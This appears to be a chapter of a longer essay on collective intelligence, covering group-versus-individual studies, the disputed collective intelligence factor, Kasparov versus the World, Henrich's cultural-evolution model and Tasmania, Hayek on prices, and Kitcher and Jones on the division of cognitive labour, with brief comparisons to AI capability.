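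The best evidence that groups can outperform their best member comes from problems whose correct solution is easy to recognise once someone explains it. In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave 760 students a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9. Solvers submitted sums in letters, such as A + D, and received the answers in letters until they had worked out the code. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone, so they probably did better than their most capable member would have done alone. Groups of two only matched the better of two individuals.

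A more famous result comes from *A Realistic Test of Individual Versus Group Consensus Decision Making* (1989), in which Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black studied 222 student teams that worked together for most of a term. On tests that students took first alone and then as a team, 97% of the teams scored higher than their best member. Scott Tindale and James Larson objected in 1992 that a team can do this on a test with many questions by agreeing with whoever knows each answer. If one student knows the answers to questions 1 to 6 and another knows 5 to 10, together they can get all ten right without either having worked out anything new. The teams therefore didn't necessarily reason better than their members, though a team is still the better choice for an employer who needs all ten answers.

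A machine that beats the average professional may still do worse than a group of professionals. Even if it beats the group, the group's best member may do better than the machine. Any claim that a machine has beaten a team should therefore include the members' scores when working separately.

### A general intelligence factor for groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor called general intelligence, or g. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) examines whether groups show the same pattern.

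Two studies tested 699 people in total. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. At the end, each group played draughts against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and its final task was an architectural design problem.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. The researchers used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores that could account for such correlations. The first factor, which they called c, explained 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second, while the next factor explained 18% and 20%. In the first study, c had a correlation of 0.52 with the draughts results.

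The 43% and the 0.28 describe almost the same thing, though the 43% sounds more impressive. If five tasks all correlate at 0.28, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or about 42%, of the total variance. Even if the tasks had nothing in common, the first factor would account for at least 20%. Woolley and colleagues also used a method that counts only the variance the tasks share, which gave 31% and 35%.

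The finding that attracted most attention was that the members' own intelligence seemed to matter little. Across both studies, c correlated only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated 0.26 with their average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower on c, and groups with more women scored higher, apparently because women did better on the eyes test.

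*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation in performance on many individual tasks. It also suggested that groups that weren't trying may have inflated the correlations between tasks, since they would do badly on all of them. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied that the data don't support this explanation.

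In *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that a general factor exists but attributed it to the members' intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group scores. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect. Their studies were small too, with 26, 40 and 40 groups.

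The finding also seems to depend on who runs the study. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators had reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. The correlation between members' average IQ and c was 0.32 in the independent studies that reported it and 0.10 in the others. This split makes the finding hard to rely on, but it doesn't imply misconduct, because the teams also used different tasks. Bates and Gupta's were closer to ordinary IQ tests, which would make individual IQ look more important.

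The review's results only partly favor individual IQ. When Rowe and colleagues combined the studies that compared group scores with later performance on a separate task, c correlated with that performance at 0.26. Members' average IQ correlated with it at only 0.06, although earlier reviews of group performance had found a correlation of about 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

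The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), covers 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It supports a general factor and finds that how members work together predicts it best, followed by their individual skill. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) describes the working process as about twice as important as skill. The 2021 analysis adds a lot of data but is not an independent check, because Woolley and another author of the original study helped write it. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), which has the same numbers of studies, people and groups, favors a model in which collective memory, attention and reasoning are separate components under a general factor. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and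 Munro, 2024), a small independent study of 85 students, found two factors rather than one, and no significant link with turn-taking, the eyes test or the share of women.

The evidence supports a modest tendency for some groups to do better than others across many tasks. It is not yet clear whether this tendency reflects more than the members' combined ability and effort. For comparisons with machines, the size of the correlations matters more than their cause. With a correlation of 0.28, a group's score on one task accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores on another. An AI system's win over a team at one task is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare on another.

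### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 the world's top-ranked chess player, Garry Kasparov, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Microsoft's MSN Gaming Zone hosted the game, which began on 21 June and lasted four months. Kasparov played white against the World Team.

The World Team played whichever move got the most votes, even if it fell short of a majority. Kasparov had 12 hours to move. Four advisers then had 12 hours to write recommendations, and the public had 18 hours to discuss and vote, with another 6 hours for checking the votes. The advisers were Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz, all aged between 14 and 19. The organisers added them because they feared a one-sided game like the one in 1996, when Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, easily beat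 a crowd of internet voters.

On its tenth move, the World Team attacked two of Kasparov's pawns with a queen move that nobody had tried in any recorded game. Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, had found the move and persuaded Pähtz to recommend it too. It won 53% of the vote. Krush then became central to the team's work. She kept a tree of possible continuations, adding suggestions and refutations from the public message board, and strong players such as the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman sent her their ideas. Participants also checked lines with chess programs.

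From the tenth move to the fiftieth, the voters followed Krush's recommendation every time, even when the other three advisers all preferred other moves. On move 18 her choice won by 43% to 35%, and on move 26 by 42.61% to 42.14%. Most of the voters could not have found these moves themselves, but they could read the analysis and judge which argument was more convincing. Groups solve letters-to-numbers problems in a similar way.

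By move 50 each side had a queen and only a few pawns left. Computers have since worked out every possible continuation from that position and shown that it was a draw with best play. The World Team lost the draw on move 54, when it followed Krush's recommendation to give up a pawn. Bacrot had recommended a queen move that would have kept the draw. Relying on one well-informed analyst had served the team for more than forty moves, but it also led thousands of voters to repeat her mistake.

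Four moves later, an email problem delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a weaker move by 49% to 44%. Many participants blamed the delay for the defeat, but the later computer analysis showed that her move would also have lost. After Kasparov's 62nd move, the World Team voted to resign. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

The game shows that a large, well-organised group of mostly much weaker players can come close to drawing with one of the best players in history. A single game is weak evidence of how strong such a group is on average. It also didn't test Condorcet's theorem, because the voters read the same recommendations and were far from independent. The two sides are hard to classify as a group and an individual, since the World Team had grandmasters and chess programs among its resources and Kasparov at times consulted two other players.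 Measuring what the 50,000 voters added would have required a series of games, some with the public voting and others with Krush and her fellow advisers choosing the moves alone.

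## How knowledge builds up over generations

Unlike the World Team, which existed for four months, a society can last for centuries and keep what its members find out, so people born later can build on that knowledge. The result is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that grow over generations beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime. Thwaites relied on cumulative culture when he learned about smelting from a sixteenth-century treatise.

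The psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich call a population of people who learn from one another a collective brain. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), they compare each person to a neuron and argue that an invention doesn't depend on one particular genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on one particular neuron.

Suppose the people of a village make fishing nets, and children learn by copying adults. Most children's first nets are worse than the ones they copied, but a few are better, through luck or experiment. If the next generation copies the makers of those better nets, the improvement spreads and becomes the new starting point. The copying has to be accurate enough to preserve the improvement, but nobody has to understand why it works.

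Muthukrishna and Henrich conclude from many historical examples that discoveries happen when existing ideas come together in one person's mind, so a larger and better-connected population should make more of them. The microwave oven began when Percy Spencer noticed that radar equipment had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan did. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived separately at natural selection, had both read Thomas Malthus and travelled among islands. However, thousands of other people had read Malthus, and hardly any of them thought of natural selection. Muthukrishna and Henrich concede that they are relying on picked examples, since nobody has studied a random sample of inventions.

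More connection between people sometimes hinders innovation, because when everyone quickly adopts the best current design, a rival that might eventually have been better gets no time to develop. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, point out that over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric. Ford's Model T then beat them on price and range, and electric cars largely disappeared for a century.

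### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004) turned part of this account into an equation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, N people practise a skill, and each has a score for how good they are at it. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the person with the highest score. The copying loss, a, is how far the most common result falls below that score, and the spread, b, is how much learners' results differ from one another.

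Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Because of that tail, the average result is 0.577b above the most common one, so the average learner ends up a − 0.577b below the expert.

The expert was also better than the average person of their own generation. On a Gumbel curve with its peak at m, the chance that one person scores below x is

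exp(−e^(−(x − m)/b))

The chance that all N people score below x is this expression raised to the power N. That gives the same curve, shifted towards higher scores by b ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. So the best of N people scores, on average, b ln N higher than the average person.

By copying the expert, learners aim b ln N above the old average, and they then lose a − 0.577b in the copying. Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

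b ln N − (a − 0.577b) = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill stops falling when this is zero, which happens at

N = e^(a/b − 0.577)

For a skill with a/b = 7, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. The skill would decline with 500 learners and improve with 1,000. The ratio a/b measures how hard a skill is to learn from others.

| Difficulty (a/b) | Learners needed to stop the decline | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
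|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.9b | +0.5b |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9b | −0.5b |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1b | −1.5b |

If a population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it keeps improving at the easiest of these skills, starts to lose the moderately hard one, and loses the hardest faster than before.

This process depends on one unusually good error that other people recognise and copy, whereas a crowd's average guess depends on errors cancelling out. A larger spread of errors therefore speeds up improvement. If everybody makes the same mistake, the average loss a is large and the spread b is small, so even a big population may lose the skill.

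The model depends on learners being able to find the expert. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size made no difference when learners copied only a parent or whatever was most common. When learners copied someone at random, population size mattered only within a certain range.

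Henrich's original paper gives a partial answer. If people copy the expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole change in skill is multiplied by p, so skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays at 616. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, adds that children often learn first from their parents and later switch to someone more successful if they see one. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

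This makes it reasonable to assume that some learners copy experts, but the figure of 616 is less certain. The extended equation gives no change when p is zero, which amounts to assuming that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as they do when copying an expert, the population needed depends heavily on how many people copy the expert. If only one learner in ten does, the population might have to be about ten times as large.

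The shape of the curve matters less. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), Krist Vaesen replaced the curve with a normal distribution and got much the same result, though populations were somewhat less likely to lose skills.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and boomerangs.

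The clearest sign of a loss is the disappearance of bone tools, which Tasmanians had made for at least 15,000 years. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear soon afterwards, as do fish bones, though one archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

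Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He excludes children and assumes that men and women practised different crafts, which leaves about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 without older people. In the model, a population of that size can maintain simple skills but not difficult ones. Henrich notes that Tasmanian stone tools became finer during the same period, as one would expect if stoneworking was one of the simpler skills.

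He also considers whether Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth making in their cool, wet climate. The Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego ate similar food in a similar but colder place, yet they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they had contact with people further north. The comparison counts against climate as the explanation, though two places can differ in many other ways.

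Vaesen and colleagues argue that Tasmanians lost much less than Henrich thought. Bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and other tools missing from the island may never have been there. Making a bone point meant breaking a long bone and grinding the end, which is easier than making the woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters that Tasmanians continued to make.

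This objection is serious because the model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first. Henrich and colleagues deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and replied that the theory depends little on any one case. It is also hard to treat Tasmania as strong evidence for the theory. Nobody has measured a/b for bone points or canoes, so one can fit the model to almost any pattern of losses by choosing suitable values.

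### Counting tools on islands

Comparing many societies is a better test. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. Islands suit the question because the sea limits who can learn from whom. Kline and Boyd counted both the tools and their working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited crab trap as sixteen, according to a newspaper column on the study by the science writer Matt Ridley.

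Larger populations on Pacific islands had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii thus had 250 times as many people but only five or six times as many kinds of tools, which fits a model in which the number of kinds rises with the logarithm of population. But the fit was loose. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people, had 43 kinds, while the Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000, had 19.

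Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as a risky environment or a mobile way of life. Only two, Kline and Boyd's and one on small-scale farmers and herders, found that population size mattered. Four of the others linked complexity only to environmental risk. Even the two positive results may have a different cause, because larger societies have more specialists, who can spend years practising one difficult craft.

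Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies counted only the people in each group, while the theory concerns everyone who shares information. Many of these groups were in close contact with their neighbours, and a band of 300 that learns from ten other bands draws on the knowledge of more than 300 people. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers who don't measure contact before they look at the tools can blame any negative result on contact they failed to count.

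More recent evidence is also mixed. According to a short review in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and several theoretical papers find that how a population is divided and connected matters more than its size.

### Generations in the laboratory

Experiments can control who learns from whom. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues put people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. Players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then copy others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

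In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna and colleagues tested how the number of people each learner can learn from, rather than group size, affects skill. Ten generations of five people had to recreate a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and leave instructions for the next generation. In one condition each person could learn from all five members of the previous generation, and in the other from only one. By the tenth generation, the least skilled person with five teachers did better than the most skilled person with one. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the first generation to tie a set of climbing knots. Skill then declined in both conditions, but faster and to a lower level when learners had only one teacher.

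Learners with five teachers copied the best one but also combined ideas from several, and Henrich's equation leaves out this combining. Access to other people's work may therefore help by letting people combine ideas, which has little to do with picking the best of N.

Other tasks have given the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved over the generations only for those who saw one plane, and it improved no more than it did for people who worked alone and made repeated attempts. Those who saw several planes may have had too much to remember. Muthukrishna and Henrich expect that access to more people helps mainly with complex tasks, and a paper plane may be too simple. This explanation would be more convincing if researchers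 could say in advance which tasks are complex enough.

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex and colleagues tested whether people have to understand a technology to improve it. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights near the hub help the wheel accelerate, and an off-centre balance can give it an initial push. The participants were arranged in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts and passed their last two designs, with the speeds, to the next person in the chain.

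The wheels became faster over the generations. But later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory. The theories didn't improve understanding overall, and they tended to narrow what people tried. For instance, people who inherited a theory about weights near the hub often ignored balance.

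François Osiurak and colleagues partly replicated this study in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021) and found that understanding did improve along with the wheels. The first experiment suggests that technology can improve without anyone understanding it, but how often this happens is uncertain. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), Derex and Boyd had people and simple computer programs make virtual objects. Human reasoning contributed a good deal to new designs, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time, and they did best in large populations that were only partly connected.

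### Toddlers and apes

The collective brain account implies that humans differ from other apes mainly in how they learn from one another. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests posed physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution.

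On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right and orangutans 59%. On the social tests, children got about 74% right, while chimpanzees and orangutans got between 33% and 36%. At that age, children are about as good as chimpanzees at dealing with objects but far better at learning from other people.

The social tests may have favored the children, since the apes had to read the signals of human experimenters. More importantly, the children were about two years old, with many years of brain development ahead of them, while many of the apes were much older. Equal scores at that age can't show that adult humans without culture would reason about objects no better than chimpanzees, and it would be unethical to raise children without culture to find out.

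### Is the chimpanzee a good analogy?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees came from two changes that can happen only once. He therefore finds it misleading to say that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, as people who expect AI to become much more capable than humans sometimes do.

Vinding argues that humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having some of each. Symbolic language let people state and pass on abstract ideas. In his view, a later mind can improve on our physics but can't repeat the step from no physics to physics. He also thinks AI won't be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees, since we already have general theories of computation, economics and evolution that would apply to it.

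Vinding adds that most of the gap opened long after humans had modern brains. *The origins of human cumulative culture* counts 16 kinds of tool, with 30 parts in total, among chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. The Hadza of Tanzania, whose toolkit is the simplest of any living hunter-gatherers, have 39 tools with 92 parts. Thwaites's shop-bought toaster alone had 157 parts. The people who designed it had the same kind of brain as the Hadza, so the difference in technology must come from culture.

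Chimpanzees may build up a little knowledge too. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group in which different animals' exploratory actions combined into a new way of using a tool, which others then learned by watching. This is a small exception, and Vinding's argument would still hold if he said "almost none" instead of "none".

A bigger problem with the idea of a step from zero to one is that such a step may be followed by a different one, even if it can't be repeated. Writing, mathematical proof and the controlled experiment were also steps of this kind, since each began at some point and led to much that had not been possible before. If we count these as mere extensions of language and technology, some future ability might be an extension in the same sense and still change the world as much as writing did.

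Vinding also uses chess to question the common picture in which all humans are close together on a scale of intelligence, with future AI far above. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner is rated about 300, and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2,882. Vinding cites an estimate of 3,600 for a perfect machine, which would put Carlsen about 2,600 points above the beginner but only about 700 below perfection. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating Kasparov.

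The example shows that the human range can be wide, but it doesn't show that there is usually little room above it. Chess may have a low ceiling because careful players can often force a draw, and the estimate of that ceiling is uncertain. Even a gap of 700 points would leave Carlsen with less than 2% of the available points against the machine. That matters more to someone competing with the machine than how far Carlsen is from a beginner.

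Knowing the general theories that describe a system doesn't let us predict what it will do. A chess novice who knows all the rules still can't predict Magnus Carlsen's next move. Vinding is probably right that we could understand an advanced AI in outline, which is more than chimpanzees can understand of us, but that understanding might not help us much in dealing with it.

### Better brains or better culture

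The opposing view is that better brains made culture possible. Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, cite the psychologist Steven Pinker as an example of a proponent. On this account, human ancestors evolved greater intelligence, which let them invent more and master harder skills, and rich cultures followed. If better brains brought about culture, a mind better than ours might bring about another such change, which we can no more imagine than a chimpanzee can imagine writing.

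Chimpanzees raised by humans have absorbed only a little of the human culture around them. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up a chimpanzee called Viki in their home. After years of training, she could say about four words. Part of the difficulty was that apes can't control their voices well, and apes that were later taught signs learned many more of them, but none came close to the language of an ordinary child.

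Supporters of the collective brain also think that brains had to change, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Henrich and Muthukrishna hold that human brains grew mainly for learning from others rather than for solving problems alone. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) simulates brain size, group size and social learning evolving together, and in the simulation culture accumulates only under narrow conditions. One condition, according to Muthukrishna and Henrich, is that the process begins with ancestors who are already good at learning by themselves.

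In Henrich's equation, better learning can make up for a smaller population. If people become slightly better at copying, so that a/b falls from 8 to 7, the population needed to keep a skill drops from 1,674 to 616. This has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7. A group of 1,000 people that had been losing a skill over the generations would begin to improve it. A modest change in individual brains could therefore have started a process that later produced most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

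This partly supports both sides. Once skill is rising, the equation contains no further threshold to cross, so better learners would improve faster, much as Vinding expects. But they could improve much faster, because cutting a by a given amount always raises the rate by the same amount, whereas each equal gain from population requires multiplying the number of people again. Vinding infers from the history of culture that a single AI system is unlikely to pull suddenly ahead of everyone else. The equation doesn't support that inference, because it doesn't determine how low a machine's copying losses could be. The wider dispute over an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, also depends on other questions.

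Stone tools might help to separate the two accounts. They survive from the whole period in which the brains of human ancestors tripled in size, and the earliest ones required skills at or just beyond the limits of living apes. If brains grew well before people made tools that demanded faithful copying, that would favor the view that intelligence came first, while the reverse order would make culture look more like the cause. But it is hard to judge how much copying each technique needed. In one study that Stout and Hecht describe, people trained in stone-knapping for an average of 167 hours. By the end they understood the method much better but had barely improved their control of the strikes, which suggests that watching an expert is no substitute for long practice.

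Stout and Hecht suspect that the abilities behind culture emerged piecemeal, with brains and culture each driving the other at different times, and that neither account has the order right. If so, the tools would show no single starting point.

Experiments could measure more directly how far individual ability can make up for having fewer people to learn from. Researchers could repeat the image-editing study with groups that differ in both reasoning test scores and number of teachers. If high scorers with one teacher improved as quickly as average scorers with five, individual ability would matter more than the collective brain account suggests. But ability would vary much less within such a study than it does between humans and chimpanzees, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about minds far outside the human range.

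## How specialists, firms and markets divide knowledge

A society can keep knowledge for centuries without any one person having all of it. Most people know a lot about their own job and almost nothing about the jobs it depends on. A can maker, for instance, needs tin but rarely knows how a tin mine works or which mines are in trouble.

### How news of a tin shortage spreads

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how people can use knowledge that is "not given to anyone in its totality". He was arguing against central planning, in which one authority directs the whole economy. A panel of experts might collect the scientific knowledge that authority needs, but Hayek thought that much of what matters is local and short-lived. A shipper may know, for example, that a steamer is about to leave half empty. Statistics convey such facts poorly to a planning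 office, because the people who compile them have to lump together things that differ in place or quality.

Prices are one way for people to respond to changes they don't know about. Hayek imagines that tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has gone or someone has found a new use for it. The few people who know about the change bid up the price. A canning company that hasn't heard about it sees that tin costs more, so it coats its cans more thinly or switches to aluminium. This raises the price of aluminium, so other companies use less of it too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although perhaps only a handful know why.

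Hayek adds that the users don't need to know the cause. This is true of a company deciding how much tin to order this week. But a company deciding whether to buy machinery that uses no tin also needs to know how long the shortage will last, and it can't work that out from today's price alone. Prices also leave out harm that nobody has to pay for, such as the damage a smelter's smoke does to its neighbours.

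Hayek concedes that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result, so his argument is more about access to information than about intelligence. A planner much cleverer than the shipper still won't know about the half-empty steamer until somebody reports it. In *Information and Economics*, a direct reply to Hayek, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argue that modern computers could handle the information that planning requires. Even if they are right about the computing, people would still have to notice the local facts and have a reason to report them honestly.

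### The limits of a person and a firm

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies, calls the amount that one person can know a personbyte. *Cesar Hidalgo on personbytes and knowledge networks* (Zuckerman, 2011) gives the example of a root canal, which takes many personbytes because dentists don't usually build their own tools. Complex products therefore need networks of people who know different things.

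Firms have limits too. CFA Institute's *Why Information Grows*, a review of Hidalgo's book of that name, describes a "firmbyte", the point at which a firm does better to work with another firm than to develop everything itself. Ford tried to do nearly everything itself at its River Rouge plant, which was completed in 1927 and employed around 100,000 people. Car makers now buy many parts from other companies. A large firm still knows far more than any of its employees, which is why some writers already call such firms superintelligent. But Hidalgo thinks knowledge in a person, a team or a firm eventually stops growing, and that society keeps learning because new teams overtake the old ones.

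Nobody has measured a personbyte, and Hidalgo's later work suggests that there is no simple way to do so. Hidalgo (2022) argues in *Knowledge is non-fungible* that one piece of knowledge can't stand in for another. If a surgeon and a pianist swap places during an operation and a concert, both events fail, however skilled the two people are. He compares pieces of knowledge to letters of the alphabet. An economy that can already spell "log" needs one new letter to spell "goal" but four to spell "camp". A count of letters or personbytes would miss these differences.

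Hidalgo instead infers what a place knows from what it produces. In one version of his method, a country's score is the average score of its products, and a product's score is the average score of the countries that make it. Each set of scores depends on the other, so he uses matrix algebra to solve for both at once. This gives a ranking, but two countries with the same score may know how to make very different things.

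The same problem affects comparisons with machines. An AI system that knew more medicine than any doctor and more law than any lawyer would have passed the limit on what one person can know. But it might still lack particular knowledge that a hospital needs, and its extra legal knowledge wouldn't make up for that.

### Knowledge in machines and standards

A dentist can use a drill without knowing how to make one, much as the plotter on the *Palau* could use a chart without surveying the coast. Chipmaking takes this reliance on other people's knowledge much further. AMD designs processors but pays TSMC in Taiwan to make them. TSMC buys the machines that print the finest patterns from ASML in the Netherlands, which buys mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. The people who run these machines need to know how to operate them and when to call for help, but not how to make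 the mirrors or lasers.

Standards also reduce how much people need to know. Chip makers and toolmakers agreed on silicon discs 300 millimetres across, so a disc can move from one company's machine to another's without either company knowing how the other's machine works.

No company in this chain could recreate the rest in any reasonable time. It would have to hire or train specialists in optics, lasers, chemistry and many other fields, and then replace the suppliers those specialists rely on. Hayek pointed out in 1945 that even a large, highly mechanized plant has to get its roof tiles and stationery from others. Large organizations, like Thwaites with his toaster, are therefore not self-sufficient. AI systems depend on the same chain because they run on the chips it produces.

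Machines store only some of what people need to know. A printing machine contains its designers' solution to the problem of printing a pattern, but technicians have to work out why the pattern has started to come out badly. If they all left, the factory would soon be unable to use its machines.

### Why a field should not put everyone on the best idea

Markets spread people across different jobs, and a research field also has to spread its members across different ideas. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) argues that a field may do this badly if every member reasons well.

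Kitcher's example is the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe favored it in 1774, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. Kitcher imagines that one morning in 1787 the evidence favored phlogiston by 51 to 49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist had followed the evidence, the whole field would have changed sides as soon as the news arrived, and nobody would have kept working on a theory that was almost as likely to be true as its rival.

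Kitcher makes the argument precisely with a simpler case, in which chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If n chemists use a method, the chance that it succeeds is

p × (1 − e^(−hn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and h measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, h is 0.2, and p is 60% for the better method and 30% for the worse one. If all 20 use the better method, they have a 59% chance of finding the structure. If 12 use the better method and 8 the worse one, the chance rises to 79%, which is the best they can do. Those eight chemists would have added only 4 percentage points to the better method, but they add 24 by using the other one. (Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances simply add up.)

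Ambition can produce a similar split. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. If all 20 chemists use the better method, each has about a 2.9% chance of the prize, but a chemist who switches alone to the other method has a 5.4% chance. Others gain by following until 15 chemists use the better method and 5 use the other, which gives the field a 76% chance of success. So chemists who care only about the prize do much better as a group than chemists who all choose the method most likely to work.

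This doesn't always happen. If a method produces results only once enough people work on it, the first person to switch gains nothing, so everyone may keep their current method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help because they can move a whole group at once.

The chemists in the model also know how promising each method is and how many colleagues are using it. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticized models of this kind. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* outlines an alternative in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches and learn the value of each only by trying it. Prize-seekers who don't know each method's value in advance could all overrate the same one, and they would then crowd into it.

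Kitcher's historical examples give the argument some support. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent. Geology benefited from du Toit's persistence. But people remember him because the theory turned out to be largely right, and a fair account of the downsides of persistence would have to include everyone who spent a career on a rejected theory that was never revived.

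### Longer training and larger teams

Dividing up a field becomes more necessary as the field grows. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that because everyone is born knowing almost nothing, as knowledge accumulates, people who want to add to it have to study for longer or learn a narrower part of it. If they specialize, they need colleagues who know the rest.

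Jones tested this with 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. Inventors' age at their first invention rose by about eight months per decade, though Jones could find birth dates for only some of the inventors, who weren't a random sample.

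Inventors studied for about as long in fields with more to learn as in other fields. They made their first invention at about 29 in almost every field, while average team size ranged from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones explains the similar ages by career choice, since fewer people would enter a field that demanded many more years of study for the same income. Inventors in difficult fields therefore learn a narrower part of the subject and work in larger teams.

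Jones calls the microprocessor "one person's inspiration, but several people's invention". Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip design. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how, and a machine that only equalled Hoff would have needed him too.

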